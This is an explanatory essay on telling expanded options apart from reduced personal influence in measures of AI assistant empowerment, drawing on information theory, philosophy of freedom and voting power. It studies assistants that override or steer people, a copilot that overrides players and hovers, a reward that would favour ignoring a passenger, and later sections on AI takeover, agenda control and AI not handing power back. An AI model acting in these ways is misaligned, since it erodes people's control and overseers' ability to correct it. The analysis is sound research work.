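# Separating expanded options from reduced personal influence in measures of AI empowerment

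## What do more options and less influence mean for a person with an AI assistant?

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment is a measure of how much an agent can affect what happens to it. Researchers first proposed it as a general motive for animals and robots, and later as something an AI assistant might increase for the person it helps. But an assistant can add to the outcomes possible for a person and, at the same time, change how much the outcome depends on what the person does.

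*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), a paper on robots that help people without guessing their goals, describes a person who wants to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. One robot moves the objects aside so the person can walk through, while another carries the person to the far end. The person gets there either way, but is still "the main actor" when walking and is passive when carried. Du and colleagues say that either kind of help may suit a given situation, and that the line between assisting people with a task and doing it for them is not clearly defined.

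A person can be passive and still control the outcome, as a taxi passenger does by choosing the destination. The example of the carrying robot doesn't show whether the robot goes where the person asks or chooses the destination itself, because the hallway has only one far end. A person's options are the distinct outcomes that can come about for them in a given situation, and their influence is how much the outcome depends on what they do. In everyday speech, the word "option" covers both, since people seldom call something an option unless they could pick it.

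The first definition of empowerment also grouped options with influence. In their 2005 paper *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv asked what a bacterium in a sugary spot, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money have in common. They answered that each is in a situation with "more options, with more potential for control or influence". Grouping the two does no harm for a lone agent in a predictable world, because the agent can choose any place it can reach. The distinction starts to matter when a second agent also affects the outcome.

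### The measures and their formulas

The formal work shares a few basic concepts. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the person is. An action is something the person or the assistant can do in that state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, someone who walks to the shop nine days in ten and to the park one day in ten has a policy of 0.9 for the shop and 0.1 for the park.

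The simplest measure counts reachable states. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) train one agent to help another by widening the other's choices. One of their measures of choice is N = |{s : p(s) > 0}|, the number of distinct states s with a positive probability p(s) of occurring n steps from now. On an open grid where an agent can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells, n moves can lead to 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so two moves can lead to 13. A state with a one-in-a-million chance adds as much to the count as a near-certain one, and Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge this loss of information.

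Entropy also accounts for how likely each place is. It is calculated as H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s) and measured in bits. Four equally likely places give 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits, the maximum for four places. The walker with the 0.9 and 0.1 policy produces only 0.47 bits. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) presented entropy as a measure of how much "choice" is involved in selecting an event, or of how uncertain one is about the outcome. Both descriptions fit a source of messages equally well, but only uncertainty fits a passenger whose driver picks one of four places at random with equal probability. The destination then has 2 bits of entropy, although the passenger had no choice in it.

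Mutual information is the entropy of the state minus the conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known: I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A). If the walker always reaches the place they set out for, no uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 0.47 − 0 = 0.47 bits. For the driver who draws lots, knowing the passenger's request does not reduce the uncertainty, so the mutual information is 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

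Two features of mutual information made it unsuitable, as it stood, for what Klyubin and colleagues had in mind. It is symmetrical, so it measures how well actions and states predict each other without regard to which causes which. It also depends on habit: 0.47 bits describes what the walker tends to do, and they are free to visit the park more often. Klyubin and colleagues therefore defined empowerment as channel capacity, the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the actions:

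C = max over p(a) of I(A;S)

The idea comes from telecommunications. The agent's actions are the signal, what the agent later perceives is the message received, and the world in between is a channel that may garble the signal. The walker reaches the maximum by choosing the shop and the park with equal probability, which gives C = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Some later work, including *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), omits the maximisation and uses the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour, a quantity called effective empowerment.

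Counting the actions open to an agent doesn't measure its control over the world, as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv explain in a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control, while an agent that can reliably force the world into either of two distinguishable states has two futures to choose from.

Capacity and the state count coincide when each action has exactly one result. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give a short proof in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field. If each action has one result, knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S|A) is zero and capacity is the largest entropy that the agent can give to the outcome. Entropy is largest when all N reachable states are equally likely, so C = log₂ N. On the open grid, this is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits after one move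 and log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits after two. In such a world, one number measures both options and influence. The first step of the proof fails if the same action can have several results, as it might, for example, when an assistant makes its own decisions.

All of these figures also depend on what the state description includes. An agent on the open grid can reach 61 cells in five moves, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues add a box that the agent can push. If the agent perceives where the box ends up, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because ending in the same cell with the box in a different place counts as a different outcome. If the agent perceives only its own position, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere. Anyone comparing two assistants therefore has to choose one state description beforehand and use it for both.

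### The four-destination example

A person lives within walking distance of a shop and a park, but a clinic and a station are too far away to reach on foot. Alone, the person can walk to the shop or the park and always arrives. Then an assistant with a car replaces the walking. The person names one of the four places, and the assistant drives. In this example, the state is only the place where the person ends up after one trip.

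The assistant comes in three versions. The obedient one goes where the person asks. The half-obedient one does so half the time and otherwise picks one of the four places at random, which may be the one the person wanted. The carrier always picks at random.

Computing capacity requires the probability of each place given each request, which depends on how the assistant responds. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, handle this for one human and one robot by holding the robot's policy fixed. The probability of a state given the human's action is then the average of its probability under each possible robot action, weighted by how likely the robot is to take that action. The same method works for the driver, as long as the driver takes the person's request into account.

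For the half-obedient assistant it goes as follows. The assistant meets the request outright with probability 0.5, and in the other half of cases it hits on the requested place by luck one time in four. That makes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Each of the other three places has a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. For someone who knows the request, the uncertainty about the destination is therefore

0.625 × log₂(1/0.625) + 3 × 0.125 × log₂(1/0.125) = 0.424 + 1.125 = 1.549 bits.

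This remainder is the same whichever place the person names, so no pattern of requests can reduce it. Capacity is therefore the maximum entropy of the destination minus this remainder. The entropy reaches its maximum of log₂ 4 = 2 bits when requests are spread evenly over the four places, so capacity is 2 − 1.549 = 0.451 bits.

The shortcut is Shannon's formula for a symmetric channel, C = log m + Σ p log p, where m is the number of possible outputs. Trîmbiţaş (2012) states in the lecture notes *Channel Capacity* that the formula applies when the rows of the probability table are reorderings of one another, and so are the columns. The half-obedient assistant's table meets this condition because it has 0.625 down the diagonal and 0.125 everywhere else.

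In practice, 0.45 bits is not much. Over many trips, and with a well-designed code, the passenger could use their requests to send at most 0.45 bits per trip to an observer who sees only where the car stops. Each reliable yes or no would therefore take a little over two trips on average, compared with one trip on foot.

The table adds a column for success, which means getting the outcome one wants. Its values are for a person who is equally likely to want each of the four places and who asks for the one they want. A person acting alone fails if they want the clinic or the station.

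| Case | Reachable states | Capacity (bits) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, on foot | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Obedient assistant | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| Half-obedient assistant | 4 | 0.45 | 62.5% |
| Carrier | 4 | 0 | 25% |

Compared with walking, the half-obedient assistant doubles the person's options and raises their success from 50% to 62.5%, but it cuts their influence by more than half. A report that gave only the number of places, or only how often passengers ended up where they wanted, would show an improvement and omit the loss of influence.

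The gain in success, though, depends on the assumption that the person wants the far places as often as the near ones. Someone who only wants to go to the shop or the park always succeeds on foot, but succeeds only 62.5% of the time with the half-obedient assistant. The assistant improves success only for people who want places within walking distance less than 62.5% of the time. The capacity column stays the same whatever the person wants, because capacity is calculated without goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues identify this absence of goals as the main contrast between empowerment and measures of how reliably a person could attain each of a range of goals.

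The result also depends on two other choices in the set-up. The first is that driving replaces walking. If the person still walks to the near places and calls the half-obedient assistant only for the clinic and the station, capacity rises to about 1.31 bits, with success at 81.25%. The loss in the table therefore comes from the substitution, since an unreliable car takes nothing away from a person who can choose not to use it. The second choice is the comparison. The half-obedient assistant reduces influence from 1 bit to 0.45 compared with the person alone, but increases it from zero compared with the carrier. Any statement about an assistant's effect thus needs a reference policy, meaning the assistant behaviour (absent, passive or random) that the effect is measured against.

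### Four ways for influence to shrink

In the table, influence falls because the assistant overrides the person's actions. Yang and colleagues study this in a setting where the person who loses influence is a bystander, who shares a space with an assistant that works for someone else. In one of their examples, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which disadvantages the rest of the team. The bystander's different actions lead to different later states when the assistant follows a reference policy, such as acting at random, but they all lead to the same state when it follows its learned policy. They add that a state can remain reachable solely because other agents bring it about, in which case reachability measures don't change even though the bystander's own actions have less effect.

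A person's options can also depend on the assistant's discretion. The obedient assistant scores 2 bits and 100% because it complies on every trip, but nothing the person does makes it comply. It could refuse to drive to the clinic tomorrow, and now that driving has replaced walking, it could refuse to drive to the shop as well. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines a person's power as what they can guarantee whatever the other party does, so the possibility of refusal counts even if the assistant never refuses. Oberman links this definition to the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination. By that standard, a passenger whose driver is free to go anywhere can guarantee reaching none of the four places, whereas on foot they could guarantee reaching two. Political philosophers disagree about whether the ability to refuse should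 count as much as an actual refusal, and the arithmetic cannot settle that question.

An assistant steers a person when it influences their choice without changing the link between choice and outcome. Oberman's example is a person who begins by asking an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them. A year later they follow the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. Their goals have not changed, but they have developed a habit of not overruling the assistant. In the example of the four destinations, the equivalent would be an obedient driver who suggests the station every morning to a passenger who has got used to agreeing. The driver would still go to the clinic if the passenger asked, but the passenger does not ask, so the driver in effect decides where they go.

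The remaining possibility is that a person's share of influence falls while its absolute amount stays the same. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes this for whole economies as relative disempowerment. People keep significant wealth and purchasing power in absolute terms, but AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions, and the visible prosperity may mask the shift. The same thing can happen in the car example. Suppose the obedient assistant also picks one of sixteen routes at random for each trip, and the description of the outcome now includes the route. The route adds log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty to the destination's 2 bits. The person's request still accounts for 2 bits, but that is now a third of the total instead of all of it. People may not care about routes, but a smaller share is worrying to the extent that they would have wanted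 a part in the newly added decisions.

Overriding shows up in the capacity column, but discretion, steering and a falling share do not. In those three versions of the story, any request the person makes still determines the destination, so the channel from request to place keeps its 2 bits, and there are still four places. Any measure of empowerment should be judged by which of these four losses it detects and whether it separates them from a gain in options.

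## How do theories of freedom and voting power separate options from influence?

Before computer scientists began to measure empowerment, economists were already trying to rank opportunity sets, the sets of alternatives from which a person can choose, by the freedom they give. Standard consumer theory values an opportunity set only by its best element, so a shopper who can no longer buy anything except their favourite product has lost nothing. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1987) disagreed in *Freedom of Choice*, comparing a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both go without food, but only the person fasting could have eaten. If the food disappears, that person eats no less than before but is no longer fasting, and Sen counts this as a real loss.

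### Counting the alternatives

How much each extra alternative adds is a further question. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave only one possible ranking, which is to count the alternatives. The axioms concern the relation "gives at least as much freedom as":

- Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} and {y} give equal freedom, whatever x and y are, because neither leaves anything to choose.
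- Strict monotonicity: {x, y} gives more freedom than {x}.
- Independence: adding the same new alternative to two sets never changes how they rank against each other.

The four places in the car example illustrate the proof. {shop} and {clinic} give equal freedom, since neither leaves a choice. Adding the park to both keeps them equal, so {shop, park} ranks level with {clinic, park}. By the same reasoning, {park} ranks level with {station}, and adding the clinic to both puts {clinic, park} level with {clinic, station}. The two places within walking distance therefore give as much freedom as the two distant ones. Swapping one element at a time in this way shows that any two sets of equal size give equal freedom. For unequal sizes, {shop, park} ranks above {shop} by monotonicity, and by independence this ranking holds when the same places are added to both sets, so a set with one more place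 always ranks higher.

Independence can give implausible rankings when options are similar. Suppose the car can also stop at the station's back entrance. {station} and {clinic} rank equally, so independence requires them to stay equal when the back entrance is added to both. But {clinic, back entrance} offers two places, while {station, back entrance} offers two doors to the same place. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compared counting options with ranking sets by the range their options span, where a near-duplicate adds little.

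The no-choice axiom has a different weakness. It ignores the value of the options, so a person who can only be in prison ranks equally with one who can only be at home. Sen holds that any overall measure of what people can do or be has to weight the possibilities, and that the weighting is "inescapably evaluational". A defender of counting can reply that the count is meant to measure the extent of freedom, not its value, a distinction Sen also makes.

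A count of reachable states has both weaknesses, and it can also include outcomes the person has no power to choose, which the economists' version avoids. The economist Bervoets, in work on situations where several people's actions jointly determine the outcome, notes that this literature defines an opportunity set as the options available to people "and among which they will make their choice", so the definition includes the power to choose. When an assistant drives to one of four places at random, the passenger faces four possible outcomes but does not have an opportunity set of four. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem therefore does not support counting the places where someone else might take a person. In *Freedom*, a set of slides on these rankings, Ryan (2012) takes the alternatives as given and accepts that this ignores "negative freedoms", meaning freedom from interference by others.

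### Getting what one would choose

Sen approached the question of who does the choosing through the liberal paradox, his 1970 theorem about whether a rule for combining everyone's preferences can leave people some private matters of their own. The theorem requires at least two people to be "decisive" over such matters, and critics asked what the word meant. Philip Pettit's *Capability and Freedom* (2001) sets out two readings. On the narrow one, a person is decisive between A and B if they can personally choose between them. On the broad one, they are decisive if the outcome follows what they would have chosen, even if someone else acts. Sen later called the first idea procedural control and the second effective power.

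Sen counts effective power as freedom, partly because of a medical case. Doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because they know the patient would refuse it, although they think withholding it lowers the chance of recovery. The patient controls nothing at that moment, yet Sen believes the doctors are serving the patient's liberty. Queen's University's published summary of a lecture by Sen gives another reason, which is that what someone would have chosen may be a very important part of freedom in an interdependent world. Other people carry out much of what affects anyone's life, so if only direct control counted as freedom, everyone would have little of it.

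On the opposing view, liberty is control. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people exercise their rights by fixing certain features of the world themselves, and that collective choice applies only to what remains. Sen also gives this view some support. *Freedom of Choice* allows that choosing may itself be a valuable activity and holds that doing something differs from choosing to do it. A driver who correctly guesses where the passenger would like to go, and sets off without listening to any request, leaves the passenger with full effective power but no procedural control. If all four places are equally likely to be the preferred one, the mutual information between preference and destination is 2 bits, while the mutual information between request and destination, with the preference held fixed, is zero. Sen objects only to treating control as the whole of liberty: "To see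 liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate."

Pettit accepts the broad reading but adds conditions. A person must routinely get what they prefer, and get it because they prefer it, which means they would have got a different option if they had preferred that one. Without this requirement, a prisoner could become free by learning to like the cell.

The other condition is that a person's options must not depend on someone else's goodwill. Someone might get whichever of A or B they prefer, but only while a powerful master favours them. Pettit argues, as in the prison case, that if this person counted as free, then someone the master constantly thwarts could become free by learning to flatter the master or to hide what they are doing, which few people would call freedom. The master can also withdraw the favour at will, so the person's preference alone does not determine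 what they get. The obedient driver meets the first condition but fails the second because the driver is free to refuse.

The parallel is not exact, because a prisoner who wants to leave cannot, whereas the favoured person can have either alternative while the favour lasts. Pettit also grants that dependence on favour comes in degrees, and that deciding how much is too much takes judgement or stipulation.

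The philosopher G. A. Cohen made nearly the opposite criticism, that Sen's language of capability made a good life sound athletic, as if people flourished only through their own choice and effort, when they are often well off because somebody looks after them. Pettit answers that a person's preference can be decisive even when others do all the work, provided they would have done something else if the person had preferred it.

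### Luck and decisiveness

The political theorist Brian Barry put a similar distinction into numbers in 1980, in an article that asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote Barry's definition of luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Decisiveness is the increase in that probability if you do try. Together they make up success:

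success = luck + decisiveness

In the car example, suppose the half-obedient assistant also picks a place at random when the passenger says nothing. A passenger who asks then reaches the place they want 62.5% of the time, and a silent passenger does so 25% of the time. Luck is therefore 25%, and decisiveness is the difference, 37.5%. A walker who doesn't try stays at home, so all of the walker's 50% success is decisiveness. Compared with walking, the assistant raises success by 12.5 percentage points and lowers decisiveness by the same amount.

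The answer changes if "not trying" means naming some other place instead of keeping quiet. Luck is then 12.5%, and decisiveness is 50%, the same as the walker's. But that 50% is an average over people who want different things. Decisiveness falls from 100% to 50% for someone who wants the shop or the park, and rises from 0% to 50% for someone who wants the clinic or the station. An average of decisiveness over everything a person might want can therefore hide a loss of influence when options increase.

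Barry used "power" more broadly, to mean the range of opposition against which a person would still be decisive. In an example from Lukes and Haglund, if Mexico's interests coincide more closely with those of the United States than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but not therefore more powerful. Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's approach, wrote of "systematic" luck, where a group regularly gets what it wants without acting because of how society is structured. Dowding's examples included capitalists under competitive party government.

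Lukes and Haglund think "luck" is the wrong word for this. An outcome may match someone's interests once by chance, as in a lottery, but a match that persists needs an explanation, which often involves power, including the power to shape what other people believe they want. Their objection doesn't change Barry's equation, but it does change how to interpret a high value for luck. If an assistant always does what a person wants without being asked, it may be well designed, or the person may have come to want whatever it provides.

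### The same split in voting

Voting theorists measure decisiveness with the Penrose-Banzhaf index, the probability that the result would change if a given voter changed sides. They measure success with the Rae index, the probability that the result matches that voter's vote. Both indices assume that every pattern of yes and no votes is equally likely, as if each voter independently tossed a fair coin.

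Ana is one of three voters under majority rule. If she votes yes, the other two can vote in four equally likely ways. If both vote yes, Ana wins but is not pivotal. If they split, which can happen in two ways, she wins and is pivotal. If both vote no, she loses. Her success is therefore 3/4 = 0.75, and her decisiveness is 2/4 = 0.5. Both figures are the same if she votes no.

The two indices are connected:

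success = ½ + ½ × decisiveness

Ana always wins when pivotal, and wins half the time otherwise, because the others have already fixed the result and Ana's vote is an independent coin toss. If D stands for decisiveness, success is D + ½(1 − D), which equals ½ + ½D. Some voting theorists therefore took the two indices for one quantity on two scales. Dubey and Shapley wrote in 1979 that the Rae index was "nothing but the Banzhaf index in disguise".

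Laruelle, Valenciano Llovera and Martínez Rico (2004) reject that conclusion in *Success versus decisiveness*. They prove that the equation holds for every voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally likely. But Barry's equation holds for any rule and any pattern of voting if luck means winning without being pivotal.

Suppose that each of the other two voters independently agrees with Ana 80% of the time. Both agree with her in 64% of votes, exactly one does in 32%, and neither does in 4%. Ana's success (how often she wins) rises from 0.75 to 0.96, and her decisiveness (how often she is pivotal) falls from 0.5 to 0.32, although the voting rule is the same. If all three always agree, Ana always wins and is never pivotal. If the other two always oppose her, she always loses and is again never pivotal. We therefore can't infer anything about someone's success from knowing that their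 decisiveness is zero.

Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) argue in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations* that measuring either success or decisiveness requires both the voting rule and the voters' behaviour. For an assistant, the corresponding inputs are how it responds to each request and how often people want and request each thing.

Even if every member votes by independent coin toss, measuring success can reveal differences that measuring decisiveness misses. Laruelle and colleagues compared voting rules proposed for a 25-member Council of Ministers of the European Union. Under the rule agreed at Nice in 2000, the Council would reject 99.2% of the proposals that Germany voted against but accept only 6.3% of those it voted for. Under a rule from the later Convention on the EU's future, the figures would be 93.0% and 37.9%. A government that wants to block proposals would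 therefore prefer the Nice rule, while one that wants to pass them would prefer the Convention's. The Penrose-Banzhaf index can't show this contrast, because under each rule Germany is equally likely to be pivotal whichever way it votes.

### Power and coalitions in recent work on AI

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks whether AI systems that gain power must take it from people, drawing on philosophers' distinction between power-over and power-to. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and power-to is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the second party is thereby disempowered. But one party can gain power-to without disempowering anyone else. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains power-to, and the patients may gain it too.

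The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that things like money and technology help with almost any goal. That argument concerns power-to, so it does not directly imply that humans will be disempowered. Bales thinks disempowerment could still result, for example if AI systems took scarce resources or used their power-to as a means of gaining power over people.

Power-to, the capacity to act, combines having an option with being the one who acts on it, so it does not separate options from influence. Bales's categories of loss come closer to separating them. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a good daily life, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. By these definitions, people could keep a wide choice of jobs, homes and friends in a society whose direction they no longer affect.

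*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report by Moon and Boudreaux (2026), studies collective influence using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a decision if its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it loses this ability when any member leaves. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. In their model, human agency can shrink because fewer people take part in decisions, because AI systems join the deciding groups, or because AI systems control which alternatives reach the people who decide.

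A three-member committee under majority rule shows what information about coalition membership adds to the voting indices. Any two members form a minimal winning coalition, so there are three such pairs. All three pairs are entirely human if every member is a person, one is if an AI system replaces one member, and none is if AI systems replace two. If members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, a remaining person is pivotal half the time in each of these committees, so the person's Penrose-Banzhaf index is the same in all of them. But two copies of the same AI system might always vote alike, in which case the remaining person is never pivotal and is on the winning side half the time by chance. The assumption of independent votes is therefore harder to defend for a committee with several copies of one system than for a committee of people.

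Control of the agenda is harder to notice. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux points out that people wouldn't know about the alternatives the AI had excluded. People can lose options this way while keeping the same voting power over the alternatives that remain.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A committee of three people who must be unanimous also fits that description, so the coalition's size and membership matter as much as its being the only one. The mathematics does not make the end state permanent, but Boudreaux gives practical reasons for expecting it to last: AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from many institutions would be costly.

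Applying the model also requires deciding who belongs to a coalition. This is easy for a board with formal votes but much harder for a manager who approves whatever a system recommends. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, but the override rate would be just as low for a manager who agrees with good advice as for one who has stopped thinking about it.

Moon and Boudreaux's metrics concern who can decide, and someone could score well on them while disliking most of the results. Laruelle and colleagues recommend the opposite emphasis for judging voting rules, because they think voters care more about getting the result they voted for than about having been crucial to it. They cite a practitioner who doubted that governments at Nice had sought pivotal positions and thought they had wanted to protect their national interests, together with like-minded countries.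 But Pettit holds that people are not free in a matter if they get what they prefer for reasons unconnected with their preference, however often that happens. More data on votes or car trips would not resolve this disagreement about value, since both sides could accept the same figures for success and decisiveness. An evaluation of an AI assistant that reports only how often people get what they want implicitly favors success over decisiveness, which is a reason to report decisiveness separately.

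## Why can the number of reachable states rise while influence falls?

Counting the places a person can reach is a sound way to measure influence as long as nobody else acts and nothing happens by chance. The logarithm of the count then equals channel capacity. The walker, for example, can reach two places, which gives 1 bit. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent attains this capacity by picking one sequence of actions for each reachable state and choosing among these sequences with equal probability.

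Mohamed and Rezende (2015) point out in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that moving at random doesn't have the same result, because several sequences may end in the same state. On an open grid, an agent can make 25 sequences of two moves. Five of them return it to its starting cell, and only one takes it two cells north.

The number of sequences also grows much faster than the number of cells. Five moves allow 3,125 sequences but only 61 end cells. In such cases, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, suggest trying a random sample of sequences and counting the different states they end in. The sample tends to miss some states. For example, only one sequence ends five cells north, so 1,000 random tries have a 73% chance of missing that cell. But in a world without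 chance, the agent can bring about at will any state found in the sample.

### What a count leaves out

When an assistant also acts, a state can occur that the person cannot bring about. Suppose the car example had a fourth driver, who ignores all requests and always goes to the station.

| Driver | Places the pair could reach together | Places that can occur | Places the requests select among |
|---|---|---|---|
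| Obedient | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Half-obedient | 4 | 4 | 1.37 |
| Carrier | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Always the station | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The "together" column counts the places that some combination of requesting and driving leads to, whatever the driver tends to do. The "can occur" column counts the places that have a positive probability after at least one request, given the driver's actual policy. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe empowerment as the logarithm of the "effective" number of states that an agent can induce by its actions, so the last column raises 2 to the power of the capacity to convert bits into a number of places. The half-obedient driver's 0.45 bits become 1.37 places. A value of 1 means that requests make no difference.

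The logarithm of the number of places that can occur, N, is a sum of three parts:

log₂ N = [log₂ N − H(S)] + H(S|A) + I(A;S)

The bracket measures how uneven the outcomes are, and it is zero if all N places are equally likely. H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the person's action, and I(A;S) is the person's influence given how they act. With requests spread evenly, the walker's 1 bit is 0 + 0 + 1, the half-obedient driver's 2 bits are 0 + 1.549 + 0.451, and the carrier's 2 bits are 0 + 2 + 0. Replacing the walk with the half-obedient driver adds 1 bit to the total, which is all a count measures, but it adds 1.549 bits of uncertainty, so influence falls by 0.549 bits.

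None of the three parts can be negative, so influence cannot exceed the logarithm of the count. But it can be lower, so a person with a thousand reachable states may have no more influence over the state than a person with only one, who has none.

Even without an assistant, chance can increase the number of reachable states while reducing influence. Ji and colleagues compare two states. From the first, an agent can reach either of two places with high probability. From the second, it can aim for any of three places but may land in a different one. The agent can reach more places from the second state, but its capacity there is lower. It still does better on average from the second state if no place is favoured in advance and it learns only later which places are rewarding. More options can therefore be worth some loss of influence.

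A stricter count would include only the places a person can reach with certainty. The walker would then have two, the obedient driver's passenger four and the carrier's passenger none. But the count would also be zero for the half-obedient driver's passenger, who gets to the requested place 62.5% of the time, and for the passenger of a driver who goes to the wrong place once in a million trips.

### Assistants that learn to widen the range of outcomes

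Du and colleagues trained assistants by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. They added a bonus for the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward:

R = R_original + c × E_human

The coefficient c sets the weight of the bonus. Du and colleagues define E_human as channel capacity but estimate it by simpler means.

In one test by Du and colleagues, heavy blocks trap a simulated person on a grid. The assistant can move the blocks and sees where they and the person are, but not where the person wants to go. To score a situation, the researchers sample 1,000 runs and take the logarithm of the number of distinct final states of the person and the blocks. The person is too weak to move a block, so block positions add to the count only if the assistant moves during those runs. If it does, the count includes the assistant's own effects.

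With four blocks around a person in the centre of the grid, the count-based assistant succeeded in all 100 trials. Du and colleagues compared it with goal inference, in which the assistant estimates the person's goal from their movements and helps them towards it. Goal inference also succeeded every time when it had only two candidate goals and one was right. Its success rate fell to 50% when every cell was a candidate, and to 55% when the two candidates didn't include the true goal. It failed when it put a block on the cell the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue, and the trial ended after 1,000 steps. For a person trapped in a corner, the difference was smaller, at 100% against 90 to 92%.

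The count-based assistant was slower, taking 4.8 steps on average compared with 2.57 for goal inference with the right short list. It could clear a path but couldn't carry anyone, so the person still took each step towards the goal. The experiment therefore didn't test the count on an assistant like the carrier.

Counting loses its meaning in a continuous world, where almost every run ends in a slightly different state. For such cases, Du and colleagues simulate random runs and use the variance of the end states, which measures how widely they scatter. They say that this proxy assumes uniform noise, and noise that is weak compared with the signal. The assumption matters because variance has two sources:

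total variance = variance between actions + average variance within each action

If the variance within actions is the same everywhere, comparing total variance also compares how much the actions contribute. An assistant that makes its own decisions breaks this assumption because the variation it adds depends on its policy.

In the car example, suppose all four places lie along one road, with the shop and the park 1 km from home in opposite directions and the clinic and the station 5 km from home in opposite directions. With requests spread evenly, each of the three original drivers produces a variance of (1 + 1 + 25 + 25)/4 = 13, against 1 for the walker. Requests account for all 13 with the obedient driver, 3.25 with the half-obedient one and none with the carrier. Even the 3.25 is misleading as a sign of influence, since it exceeds the walker's 1 only because variance gives more weight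 to places that are further apart.

The meta-review from NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, lists the noise assumption and the simple test settings as clear limitations but calls the work a good step forward.

Du and colleagues also tried the variance bonus on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft at a marked site. A copilot program receives the player's inputs and can replace them, but it can't see the site. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained using the bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the first copilot and 17% with the second.

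In this game, the assistant acts through the same controls as the person. The variance of the lander's position doesn't depend on whose inputs moved it, and Du and colleagues note that the empowerment of the two is coupled. When they gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and just hover. Participants' comments suggested that even the well-tuned copilot added stability but reduced their left and right control. Participants rated their control higher with the bonus, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Both conditions had a copilot, so these ratings don't show how much control the players would have had alone.

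A trial with simulated pilots separates success from influence more clearly. A pilot that took no actions never landed on its own, but it landed 9.7% of the time with the best copilot trained with the bonus, so all of its success was what Brian Barry calls luck.

### Which actions enter a measure of choice?

Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn from watching another agent, which they call the leader. They define three measures of the leader's choice:

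- Discrete choice is the reachable-state count given earlier.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the state n steps from now.
- Immediate choice looks only one step ahead and assumes that each action leads to a different state. It then equals the entropy of the leader's next action.

All three depend on how the leader behaves, which can reverse the ranking of the drivers. If a passenger asks for the shop nine times in ten and otherwise for the park, the obedient driver produces 0.47 bits of entropy, while the carrier produces 2 bits. A driver rewarded for entropic choice in this form would get a higher reward by ignoring the passenger.

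A helper could raise the entropy by varying its own behaviour, so Franzmeyer and colleagues condition discrete and entropic choice on the helper's actions. Entropic choice becomes H(S | helper's actions), the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the helper's actions are known. If the environment is deterministic, the remaining variation must come from the leader, so the corrected measure tracks influence. For example, if a helper stands on a switch that holds a door open, the leader can still decide whether to go through.

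The correction rightly gives the carrier a score of zero, because anyone who knows where the car went knows the destination. But the obedient driver also scores zero for the same reason, even though it went to the clinic because the passenger asked. The version that Franzmeyer and colleagues use for small grids simplifies further by assuming that the helper stays still for the next n steps. Under that assumption the car stays parked and the passenger goes nowhere, so every driver again scores zero. The corrected measure therefore leaves out influence that a person exercises through the assistant, which is how people usually use assistants.

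Immediate choice is the same with or without the correction. Its formula includes neither the helper's action nor the outcome, so a helper can change it only by changing the situation in which the leader acts. The carrier's passenger scores the full 2 bits if they request all four places equally often, even though the requests have no effect. A passenger who always wants and requests the clinic scores zero with any driver.

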